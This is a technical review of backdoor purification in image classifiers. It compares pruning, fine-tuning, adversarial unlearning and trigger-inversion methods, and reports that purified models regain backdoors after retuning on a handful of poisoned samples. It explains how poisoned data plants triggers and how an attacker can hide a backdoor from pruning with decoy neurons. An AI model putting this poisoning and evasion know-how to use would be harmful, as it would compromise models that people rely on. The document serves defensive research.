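# Backdoor purification and rapid re-learning: when a low attack success rate does not mean the backdoor is gone

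## Backdoors, purification and how success is scored

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned link between a trigger, which is a pattern in the input, and an output that an attacker has chosen. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by adding poisoned samples to the training data, which contain the trigger and teach the model to produce the attacker's output. Anyone who outsources training or downloads a trained model runs this risk, and often lacks the data or computing power to retrain from scratch. The alternative is purification, which changes the trained model's weights, usually using a small set of clean data, until the trigger stops working.

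Purification methods do well on the standard test, which measures how often the trigger still works. But many purified models regain the backdoor after brief training on a few poisoned samples, far faster than a model that never had it would learn it. A failed trigger is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. This is partly because of what purification methods optimise and how their designers score them. Most of this research is on image classifiers, and its vocabulary comes from that field.

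### How poisoned samples plant a backdoor

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) illustrates the attack with a classifier that has numbered classes. The attacker picks class 4 as the target and a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger, stamps the square on a random subset of the training images, and relabels those images as class 4. During normal training, a stamped image of a 7 produces a large loss until the network classifies it as 4. Because the stamped images have only the square in common, gradient descent strengthens the internal features that respond to it. The other images keep their correct labels, so the network still learns to classify unstamped images correctly. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of stamped images without hurting the model's ordinary performance.

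A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one per class. Moving an image from the region of 7s into the region of 4s normally takes a large change. In a backdoored model, a change no larger than the trigger can move an input from anywhere in the space into the target class's region. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a perturbation computed for one particular image, and it makes an untampered model misclassify that image.

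Four attacks recur in the experiments on re-learning. BadNets uses a fixed patch as its trigger. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a 3-by-3 checkerboard in the lower right corner. Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and the same paper used random noise for this. SSBA, the sample-specific backdoor attack, computes a different, barely visible trigger for every image. The label-consistent attack (LC) puts its trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so that anyone inspecting the data won't find a wrong label.

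Researchers also test against low-separability attacks, in which triggered images produce internal features close to those of ordinary images from the target class. Refool uses reflections like those in a window pane as its trigger, SIG overlays sinusoidal stripes, and Narcissus computes a faint pattern that reinforces the features a network already associates with the target class.

### Attack success rate, clean accuracy and poisoning rate

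The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Careful evaluations leave out images that already belong to the target class, since the attack would appear to succeed on them even without a backdoor. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the common rate of 5% means 2,500 poisoned images.

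Purification need not bring ASR all the way to zero, because even a model that never saw the trigger misclassifies a few triggered images as the target class by accident. The clean CIFAR-10 model of Min and colleagues did this on 0.6 to 0.9% of triggered images, depending on the attack. When the attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one, papers usually define ASR as the relative drop in accuracy that the trigger causes, which gives higher figures.

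Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, wrote the aim of purification as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; R_{cl}(\theta) + \lambda\, R_{bd}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, $R_{cl}$ is the error rate on clean inputs (one minus clean accuracy), $R_{bd}$ is the attack success rate, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The objective therefore combines the same two scores that papers report. The defender cannot compute $R_{bd}$ without the trigger, so every purification method has to substitute something else for it, and the four families differ mainly in what they substitute.

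### Pruning

Pruning methods are meant to delete the neurons that carry the backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) observed that triggered inputs activate neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. Their defender runs a clean validation set through the suspect network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes neurons one by one, starting with the most dormant, and stops when clean accuracy falls below a set threshold. Finally, the defender briefly trains the pruned network on the clean data in the ordinary way to repair the damage.

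The first neurons deleted do not respond to any input, so removing them changes nothing. As deletion continues, the ASR collapses while clean accuracy holds, and clean accuracy begins to fall only later. The stopping rule has to rely on accuracy because the defender sees only the accuracy curve and cannot tell when the ASR has collapsed. The whole procedure reduced the ASR from 77% to 2% on a speech recogniser and from 100% to zero on a face recogniser.

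Liu and colleagues also built an attack to evade pruning. An attacker who expects pruning can prune the network first, train the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then put the deleted neurons back as decoys. The defender then prunes the decoys. In the face recogniser, the backdoor survived pruning until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning after pruning still disabled the backdoor, because it was now in neurons that clean images activate and fine-tuning therefore changes.

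Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) replaces the rule of thumb about dormancy with an optimisation. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, nudged the weights and biases of each neuron by a small percentage, in whatever direction raised the loss on clean images most. Backdoored networks broke down sooner than clean ones, and they mostly broke down towards the target class, with no trigger in sight. Neurons that are sensitive to such nudges are thus probably the ones that serve the backdoor. ANP searches for a mask over neurons that makes the network insensitive:

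$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

The network has n neurons with weights w and biases b. The mask m holds one number per neuron, where 1 keeps the neuron's weights and 0 removes them, and ⊙ multiplies all the weights (or the bias) of a neuron by that neuron's number. $\mathcal{L}$ is the average classification loss on the small clean set. The vectors δ and ξ are the nudges to weights and biases, ε is the largest nudge allowed, and α balances the two terms. The algorithm starts with every mask value at 1 and alternates between making the nudges more harmful and improving the mask. At the end, it deletes the neurons whose mask value is below a threshold and leaves the others unchanged.

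ANP keeps the loss on clean images low under the worst small disturbance of the neurons. It needs little data because a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, has only 4,810 neurons, compared with 11 million weights. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Wu and Wang cut the ASR by an average of 96 percentage points across six attacks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On the same test, Fine-Pruning cut the ASR by 76 points, and the Blended attack still worked on 65% of triggered images.

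The threshold is a weakness of the method. In their 2024 comparison, Min and colleagues tried values from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported the result with the best combination of ASR and clean accuracy. This is fair to the method, but a real defender could not choose the threshold this way.

### Fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning continues training the backdoored model on the clean set with the usual classification loss, which moves all the weights slightly. The defender hopes this will remove the backdoor, although the loss has no term that targets it.

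Liu and colleagues explained early on why fine-tuning may fail to remove a backdoor. If the backdoor's neurons are dormant on clean images, clean accuracy does not depend on their weights, and the gradient for those weights is close to zero. Fine-tuning therefore has, in their words, "no incentive" to change them. In their traffic-sign experiment, fine-tuning alone lowered the attack success rate only from 99% to 92%.

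The poisoning rate also matters. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that plain fine-tuning works against backdoors from heavily poisoned data (10% or more for most attacks) but fails on lightly poisoned data. Across four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, it lowered the average ASR only from 90% to 74%. They plotted the features, the model's internal representation just before the final layer, and saw a likely cause. Triggered images form their own cluster after heavy poisoning by the Blended attack, but after light poisoning they are mixed in with genuine images of the target class, and gentle training on clean data does not separate them.

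A crude remedy supported this diagnosis. When the same team replaced the final layer, the classifier, with random weights, froze it, and trained only the layers below, the average ASR fell to 15%. Clean accuracy dropped by almost three points. Feature Shift Tuning (FST) is the refined version. It re-initialises the classifier at random and then trains the whole network on

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(w;\phi(\theta;x)),\,y)\big]+\alpha\,\langle w,\,w^{ori}\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_2=C$$

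The pair (x, y) is a clean image with its correct label, and 𝔼 is the average over the clean set. The function φ, with weights θ, turns the image into features, f, with weights w, turns the features into a class, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. The classifier weights of the backdoored model are $w^{ori}$. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when w points the same way as $w^{ori}$. Minimising it drives the new classifier away from the old one, which forces the features to shift too. The factor α sets the strength of that push. The constraint fixes the length of w at C, which the method sets to the length of $w^{ori}$. Otherwise, training could lower the inner product without limit by letting w grow. FST needs about 10 passes over the data and still worked with 50 clean images. Beyond clean loss, it constrains the direction of the last layer's weights.

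*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu et al., 2023) introduces FT-SAM, which still fine-tunes on clean data but changes the optimiser. At each step it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights shift a little. It also acts most strongly on neurons with large weights, which Zhu and colleagues hold responsible for the backdoor.

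In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) measured the curvature of the loss and found that backdoored models settle in sharper minima than clean ones, which independently supports the idea. They also note that the approach needs two passes through the network for every update and loses some clean accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues tested defenses against the Input-aware attack, which generates a new trigger for each image. They report an ASR of 1.5% after FT-SAM, 64% after ANP and 67% after plain fine-tuning. Wu and Wang had reported less than 1% for ANP against the same attack. The two papers use different settings, but the gap is large enough that no single ASR should be read as a property of the method.

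### Adversarial unlearning

A defender who does not know the trigger can look for the worst pattern that could be one, and train the model to ignore it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, turned this into the method I-BAU, with the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C_\delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

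The model f has weights θ, the clean set holds n images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is again the classification loss. The perturbation δ is a candidate trigger that the method adds to every image, and $C_\delta$ caps its size. A single δ has to disrupt all the images, as a real trigger does, whereas ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each image.

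Each round starts with δ at zero and uses gradient ascent to make it cause as much error as possible. The method then updates the weights so that the images with δ added get their correct labels. When these two steps were simply alternated, the ASR varied widely from run to run. I-BAU therefore also estimates how the worst δ would change with the weights and includes that in the update, which is the "implicit hypergradient" of the title. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class, and 100 clean images were enough in the hardest test. I-BAU constrains the loss under the worst perturbation of limited size when the same perturbation is applied to all images.

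That covers triggers made of one fixed pattern added to the image. Wei and colleagues objected in 2023 that it gives no guarantee against triggers that vary from image to image or that warp the image instead of adding to it. Their own method, Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), goes back to perturbing each image separately but uses the backdoored model as a reference. If a triggered image fools the backdoored model and still fools the partly purified one, both models give it the same wrong label. SAU therefore searches for perturbed images on which the two models make the same mistake, called shared adversarial examples. It then trains the purified model until it either classifies them correctly or at least disagrees with the backdoored model.

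If the trigger fits inside the range of perturbations searched, reducing the number of shared mistakes also reduces the ASR. The number of shared mistakes is the tightest of the substitutes for $R_{bd}$ because it provably bounds the ASR from above, but it bounds only the ASR.

### Trigger inversion and relabelling

The remaining family of methods tries to reconstruct the trigger. Defenders then stamp it on clean images, keep the correct labels, and fine-tune the network on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

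Neural Cleanse exploits the shortcut. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images from all other classes to that class. The search jointly minimises the patch's size and the loss towards the suspected class. In a clean model all these patches are fairly large, but in a backdoored model one is far smaller than the rest. An outlier test identifies this patch, which approximates the trigger, and its class is the target. Wang and colleagues assume that the trigger is small and that most classes have no backdoor. They also note that the reconstructed patch may look somewhat different from the real trigger, because the search finds the smallest patch that works.

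Blended patterns and image-specific triggers strain those assumptions, and later work moved the search inside the network. The method BTI-DBF, by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, begins by separating the features that ordinary classification needs from the rest. *BAN* (2024), a paper that proposes a repair to the method, gives this step as

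$$\min_{m}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)$$

where x is a clean image and y its correct label, g(x) are the features that the network computes from it, $f_L$ is the final layer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. The mask m holds a number for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies them one by one. The first term is small when the features inside the mask suffice for the right answer. The second, with its minus sign, makes the objective small when the features outside the mask are useless for the right answer, and those are the suspects.

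BTI-DBF then trains a generator that alters images so that the benign features stay the same and the suspect ones change as much as possible. The defender fine-tunes on clean images and on the generator's output with correct labels. Fine-tuning constrains the loss on reconstructed triggers, which equals the loss on real triggers only if the reconstruction is good.

BTI-DBF often recovers the trigger poorly. According to *BAN*, nothing in its formula stops the mask from filling up with ones, which would leave no suspect features. *REFINE* (2025) shows BTI-DBF recovering a BadNets patch well but a Blended pattern poorly. Against the trigger in *Checkerboard* (2026), a dense pattern over the whole image, the images it generated were spread evenly over all classes, which means it had found no trigger. However, in the 2024 experiments of Min and colleagues, BTI-DBF reduced the ASR of Blended to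 0.00%. The set-ups differ, so these results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that fine-tuning against a poor copy of the trigger can be enough to make the real one fail.

### What no objective contains

All of these objectives describe the model when purification stops. Each constrains the clean loss, plus a loss under disturbed neurons, a direction of the last layer, a loss under perturbed images, or a loss on reconstructed triggers. None penalises fast re-learning, which would require a term that measures the trigger's effect after some further training on poisoned data.

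ANP and FT-SAM come closest in form, since both look at nearby weights as well as the current ones. But they evaluate the loss on clean images there, and a model can be stable on clean images throughout a neighbourhood that also contains weights with a working backdoor. Liu and colleagues described a related problem in 2018. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker has chosen, and they could not rule out starting points with a nearby minimum that preserves the backdoor. They suggested adding noise to the weights first; with enough noise, fine-tuning amounts to training from scratch. Path-Aware Minimization, a later method, tries to address the weakness by pushing the purified weights further from the backdoored ones.

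### How much depends on the clean data

Every objective above uses clean data, and papers mostly assume that the defender has good data. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, using seven attacks and seven purification methods. The poisoning rate was 10%, and the clean set was always 5% of the size of the training set, but its source varied. One set contained clean images that the model had already seen in training, selected with perfect knowledge of which ones were poisoned. Another contained images held out from the same source. The remaining sets were less like the training data and consisted of images with altered brightness, synthetic images from generative models or, for CIFAR-10, scaled-down photographs from the larger ImageNet collection.

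Images from the training set preserved clean accuracy best but were not always best at disabling the backdoor. Plain fine-tuning on them worked poorly against Blended, and unseen images worked better. Wei and colleagues think unfamiliar data pushes the weights further from their backdoored starting point, which is plausible and fits what others found about distance in weight space. The benefit was unreliable, and where familiar data already worked, unfamiliar data sometimes raised or lowered the ASR.

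The loss in accuracy was large. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning on reserved images gave 88.7% clean accuracy and an ASR of 1.9%, while fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs gave 76.4% and 1.7%. The ASR alone would not show this difference. ANP, which deletes some neurons and leaves the rest unchanged, lost about half as much accuracy from the same change of data. The most extreme result was on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. FT-SAM with synthetic images reduced the ASR of BadNets there to 0.04%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 15%. The trigger failed because the model misclassified most images.

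The 2025 paper recovers part of the lost clean accuracy by adjusting each auxiliary image slightly until the backdoored model classifies it correctly with confidence, which moves the image closer to the model's training data. For plain fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs, this raised clean accuracy from 76.4% to 85.1%. In several other combinations the ASR rose slightly, as one would expect if the images' unfamiliarity had helped weaken the backdoor.

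### Two reference points

The obvious standard for judging whether a backdoor is gone is a clean model, which has the same architecture and task but was never trained on poisoned samples. The backdoor has been removed if the purified model responds to the trigger, and to training on the trigger, as the clean model does.

A clean model may be too strict a baseline, because it might be impossible to adjust a backdoored model until the two are equivalent. Exact purification addresses this doubt. The defender is assumed to know the real trigger, stamps it on clean images, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes. Min and colleagues stamped the trigger on 10% of the tuning images and trained for 20 passes. This is trigger inversion with a perfect reconstruction, and nobody could use it against an unknown attacker, but it shows what the same backdoored weights can become when the training signal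 is right.

On the conventional scores neither reference stands out. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the 2024 experiments give these averages over BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, untreated | 94.6 | 99.1 |
| Clean model | 95.1 | 0.7 |
| Exact purification | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| FST | 94.0 | 0.7 |
| ANP | 93.7 | 1.5 |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6 | 1.5 |
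| I-BAU | 93.1 | 2.9 |
| FT-SAM | 93.1 | 3.0 |

FST matches the clean model on ASR and beats exact purification on both ASR and clean accuracy. By these two measures, knowing the trigger gives exact purification no advantage over FST, and the advantage appears only when training resumes.

Purified models are often trained further. Min and colleagues point out that people fine-tune them for their own tasks, including critical ones. The data for fine-tuning may come from the web, from users or from a contractor, and whoever planted the original backdoor may be able to add to it. An attacker normally has no access to a purified model's weights and cannot retrain it, but the new owner will do so for the attacker if the fine-tuning set contains a few poisoned samples.

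## Re-learning from a handful of poisoned samples

Min and colleagues tested how readily purified models regain a backdoor. In their test, called the retuning attack, they briefly trained purified models on a small set of images, a handful of them poisoned, and then measured the ASR again. A similar test had been used in machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen training data. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) measured how long a scrubbed network took to re-learn the forgotten data and compared this with the time taken by a network that had never seen the data. They took quick re-learning as a sign that the information was probably still in the weights.

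### The retuning attack

For CIFAR-10, the retuning set holds 1,000 images, or 2% of the training data. Almost all are ordinary training images with correct labels, which Min and colleagues included because training on poisoned images alone would damage clean accuracy. The few others are poisoned. Training runs for five epochs (passes over the set) at a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the rate at which the original training had started. The number of poisoned images depends on the attack and the dataset:

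| Attack | CIFAR-10 (of 1,000 images) | CIFAR-100 (of 1,000) | Tiny-ImageNet (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Blended | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| SSBA | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| Label-consistent (LC) | 2 | not tested | not tested |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the original CIFAR-10 attack used 2,500 poisoned images. Re-learning with five images uses 0.2% of that number, and the single image used for Blended is 0.04%. The difference in exposure is even larger, because the original training ran for 100 epochs and re-learning runs for five. The network processed poisoned images about 250,000 times during the original training, compared with 25 times when re-learning from five images and five times for Blended.

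Min and colleagues describe the poisoned images used for re-learning as less than 1% of the original number. That is right for CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, but the share is higher in some other settings, though still tiny. On CIFAR-100, 35 SSBA images are 1.4% of the original 2,500, and at a 1% poisoning rate, where the original attack had only 500 poisoned images, ten SSBA images are 2%.

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the networks start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and both the original attack and the retuning use a learning rate of 0.001. This gentler training is a likely reason for the larger counts, though Min and colleagues don't explain them. They left out the label-consistent attack because it did not reliably plant a backdoor on these datasets. All their results are means over three random seeds.

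The test requires access to the model's weights, so the same paper adds an attack that only queries the model. The retuning images come from the original training data and keep the original classes, so the exact numbers may not hold when an owner fine-tunes the model for a new task with new classes.

### Attack success before and after

These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. Each cell gives the ASR in percent before and after retuning.

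| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |
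| Exact purification | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| Clean model | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |

With BadNets, the attack success rate after re-learning returns to 100% for all five practical methods, compared with 0.20% for the clean model and 1.08% for exact purification. The other attacks recover less uniformly, but their success rates still reach at least 54% for every practical method.

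The ASR before retuning does not predict the ASR afterwards. BTI-DBF reduced Blended's ASR to 0.00%, but retuning with a single poisoned image brought it back to 99.8%. FST matched the clean model on average ASR, but its average after retuning was 94%, higher than ANP's 84%. Combining two of the methods did not help either. Min and colleagues fine-tuned on BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers with a sharpness-aware optimiser like FT-SAM's, and retuning still brought the ASR to between 92% and 100%.

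Clean accuracy changes by less than 1.6 percentage points across the whole table, and it rises slightly for the models purified with I-BAU. An owner who watched only accuracy would mistake the re-learning for ordinary fine-tuning.

Stable accuracy also matters for interpreting the result, since a network can appear to recover something because everything else has broken. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a case from unlearning in which a model treated with SCRUB recovered within four to five epochs of re-exposure to five forgotten samples, but had 0% accuracy on the data it should have kept. The retuned backdoor models still classify ordinary images about as well as before, so such a collapse cannot explain their high ASR.

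### Other networks, poisoning rates and datasets

Min and colleagues repeated the test with two larger networks, two other poisoning rates and two other datasets. The next table gives the number of combinations of purification method and attack in each setting. It leaves out exact purification and the few cases where a method had failed to suppress the backdoor.

| Setting | Combinations | Ended below 50% ASR | Lowest ASR after retuning | Highest for the clean model |
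|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 5% | 20 | 0 | 54.9% (ANP, Blended) | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% | 20 | 1 | 32.2% (FT-SAM, Blended) | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 1% | 14 | 4 | 0.8% (ANP, Blended) | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 5% | 20 | 3 | 17.9% (I-BAU, BadNets) | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161, 5% | 19 | 5 | 12.2% (FT-SAM, LC) | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 5% | 9 | 1 | 46.1% (BTI-DBF, SSBA) | 1.9% |
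| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, 5% | 9 | 1 | 38.1% (BTI-DBF, Blended) | 2.7% |

In 96 of the 111 combinations, the trigger worked on at least half of the triggered images after retuning. Only one combination ended with an attack success rate as low as the clean model's. The main pattern holds up well, but Min and colleagues overstate it slightly when they write that all purification methods quickly recover the backdoor.

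The clearest exceptions are on ResNet-50. I-BAU ended at 17.94% for BadNets and 23.73% for the label-consistent attack, and FT-SAM ended at 17.96% for the label-consistent attack. The clean ResNet-50 ended at about 4% on both attacks, so some of the backdoor did come back in the purified models, but far less than elsewhere.

The exceptions with I-BAU and FT-SAM are inconsistent across networks, so they are weak evidence that either method sometimes removes a backdoor more thoroughly. I-BAU's ASR for BadNets after retuning was 100% on ResNet-18, 18% on ResNet-50 and 91% on DenseNet-161. ResNet-50 isn't generally slow to re-learn either, since BTI-DBF's ASR on that network returned to 100% with the same five BadNets images. Min and colleagues don't discuss these cases or report the spread across the three seeds. The 18% mean could come from three similar runs, or from one run in which ASR rose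 above 50% and two in which it barely rose, and these possibilities would need different explanations.

FST is the only method with no result below 50%. Its lowest figure in any setting is 56%, a poor result for the method that looked best on the conventional scores.

Only ANP against Blended at 1% poisoning matched the clean model. After training on one poisoned image, its ASR was 0.82%, compared with 2.77% for the clean model. By the clean-model standard, ANP removed the backdoor, at least as far as a test with one poisoned image can show. This test can reveal a leftover backdoor, since one image brought ANP's ASR to 55% when the original poisoning rate was 5%. It is unknown whether two or three images would have revealed one at 1%.

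At 1% poisoning, SSBA worked on only 80% of triggered images before purification. FST's 80% after retuning is therefore a complete recovery, and BTI-DBF's 37% is nearly half the original rate.

### Why the clean model is essential, and why the window is narrow

Training on poisoned samples is how attackers make backdoors in the first place. A rise in ASR under such training would be unremarkable on its own, because any sufficiently large network will learn the trigger if it gets enough examples. The informative quantity is the difference from a clean model that receives the same images for the same number of epochs:

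$$A_k=\mathrm{ASR}\big(T_k(\theta_{pur})\big)-\mathrm{ASR}\big(T_k(\theta_{cl})\big)$$

Here $\theta_{pur}$ and $\theta_{cl}$ are the weights of the purified and the clean model, $T_k$ is retuning with k poisoned images, and $A_k$ is the re-learning advantage at a dose of k images. The advantage is 100 − 0.2 = 99.8 percentage points for FST and BadNets with five images, and 54.9 − 8.1 = 46.8 points for ANP and Blended with one image.

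With no poisoned images, both models' attack success rates should stay near zero, and so should the difference between them, $A_k$. With very many, both rates approach 100% and the difference disappears again. The test can detect a leftover backdoor only with a number of poisoned images in between, where the purified model learns the trigger and the clean model does not.

The usable range of sample counts is narrow. According to Min and colleagues, ten BadNets samples on CIFAR-10 would already raise a clean model's ASR significantly, though they don't give the figure. They used five, so doubling that number would start to spoil the comparison. With Blended, the test can't use fewer than one image, and the clean model already reaches an ASR of 8.12% with one. Part of that may be due to how they test Blended, because they mix the pattern into test images at twice the strength they used in the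 original poisoning.

They justify the test by writing that a clean model cannot learn a backdoor, but this is true only at the small doses of poisoned samples they chose. They kept the doses small partly to keep the clean model's ASR low, so a clean-model ASR of 1% is no evidence that clean networks resist backdoors in general. The comparison still holds, because the purified models received the same doses and their ASRs mostly did not stay low.

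The clean-model control is also somewhat noisy. Its results should not depend on the poisoning rate of the backdoored models it is compared with, but the paper reports the clean model's ASR after retuning with Blended as 8.12% alongside the models with 5% poisoning and 2.77% alongside those with 1%. For BadNets, the two figures are 0.20% and 1.50%. The clean model's scores before retuning are identical in both places, so these look like separate retuning runs on the same model. Differences of about five points therefore mean little. Noise of this size can't explain the gap of more than 50 points between most of the purified models and the clean one, but the exceptions that ended between 12% and 24% are harder to interpret.

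Min and colleagues also report results for only one number of poisoned images per attack on each dataset, and give the ASR only at the end of the five epochs. Their results show that purified models learn the backdoor from a number of images that isn't enough for clean models, but not how much faster they learn it. A clean ResNet-18 might need 20 BadNets images to reach 100% ASR, or it might need 200. Plotting the ASR of both models against the number of poisoned images would show how large the difference is, and whether the models that resisted the backdoor would learn it from slightly more images.

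### From fast re-learning to residual features

Min and colleagues infer from the quick return of the ASR that some backdoor features remain in the purified models. The quick return is well supported. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, also found that retuning raised the ASR above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted. The inference needs more care, because other differences between a purified and a clean model could also affect how fast they learn.

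Starting from a backdoored model and training it lightly is not enough to cause fast re-learning. Exact purification starts from the same backdoored weights and also fine-tunes them on a small dataset, yet the resulting model resists retuning. This is partial evidence against the possibility that a model that has been attacked and then repaired, often on a small dataset, learns any new trigger quickly.

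But exact purification isn't a neutral control either, because its correctly labelled triggered images teach the opposite of what retuning teaches. The model may resist retuning because it has learned to ignore this particular trigger, while part of the old pathway remains. There is slight evidence for this at best. In 17 of the 25 combinations of setting and attack, the exactly purified model ended with a lower ASR than the clean model, which had never had a backdoor, but most of these gaps are within the noise. Still, if removal means that the model responds to training as a clean model does, then extra resistance is also a departure from that standard.

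A stricter control would give the purified model a different trigger. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) used this type of control with invented facts in a language model. Some copies of the model learned a fact, others saw the same names and possible answers without the fact, and others learned a wrong answer to the same question. All copies then received the same further training, which made them partly forget. The copies that had learned the correct fact re-learned it faster than those that had only seen the names and possible answers, while having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage. Familiarity with the names or the question was therefore not enough to explain the faster re-learning.

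The equivalent test for backdoors would be to retune a purified model on a trigger it has never encountered, with the same target class and number of images. If the model learned the new trigger as slowly as a clean model does, the fast re-learning would be specific to the old trigger. If it learned the new trigger as quickly as the old one, the purified model would be easy to backdoor with any trigger. Another test could pair the old trigger with a new target class. Fast learning there would suggest that the network still detects the trigger, whether or not it still links the trigger to the original class. Min and colleagues report neither experiment.

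The scale of the weights is a less obvious confound. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that the information left in a model does not by itself determine how quickly fine-tuning restores a lost ability. Rescaling a network's weights can leave all its outputs unchanged but make gradient descent restore the ability much faster or more slowly. In one of the paper's language-model tests, a model that had never learned the target task learned it faster than a model that had learned it and then had it removed. Re-learning speed is therefore not a direct measure of how much information remains, and slow re-learning doesn't prove that all of it is gone.

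The purification methods change the weights in very different ways. ANP deletes whole neurons, for example, while FST replaces the last layer and keeps the norm of its weights fixed. The same learning rate in the retuning attack may therefore amount to a larger effective step in one purified model than in another. Min and colleagues used one learning rate per dataset, so small differences between methods, such as ANP's 84% against FST's 94%, are weak evidence about which method leaves more of the backdoor behind.

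Residual structure is still the most plausible explanation for the large gap between purified and clean models. To explain the gap, a general readiness to learn would have to be extraordinarily strong, since one Blended image, processed five times, raises the ASR from under 1% to almost 100%. It would also have to arise from five methods that change the network in quite different ways. All five methods, however, start from a backdoored model and never train on its real trigger.

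FST replaces the backdoored classifier, but the BadNets backdoor still returns fully during re-learning. Since the old classifier is gone, the layers below it probably still represent triggered images in a way that a new classifier can quickly learn to use.

Retuning can't confirm that, because it changes the network and we then observe only the outputs. Locating the leftover structure requires intervening on parts of the network. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes such an intervention in speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. These models re-learned the first language faster than control models did. The researchers then swapped groups of layers between one of these models and a control and measured the advantage again. It shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, so those layers accounted for much of it. A similar swap between a purified and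 a clean image classifier could show which layers make a backdoor easy to restore. Min and colleagues instead looked for an explanation in weight space, along the straight line from the backdoored model to its purified version.

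## The path in weight space between the backdoored and the purified model

A toy model with two weights, which does not come from any of the papers, illustrates how a trigger that has stopped working can come back quickly. Let a be how strongly the model detects the trigger, and b how strongly that detection drives the target output. The trigger's effect is the product ab, and the backdoor fires when ab reaches 1. Each training step on poisoned samples adds 0.25b to a and 0.25a to b.

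Suppose purification cuts the link to the output but keeps the detector, which leaves a = 2 and b = 0. The trigger now has no effect. One training step raises b to 0.5 while a stays at 2, so ab is 1 and the backdoor fires. A clean model might start from a = b = 0.1. Each step then multiplies both numbers by 1.25, and the backdoor fires only after 11 steps. The purified model learns the backdoor faster even though the trigger initially had less effect on it (0 versus 0.01). This happens because the speed of learning depends on a and b separately, not just on their product, which alone determines the ASR.

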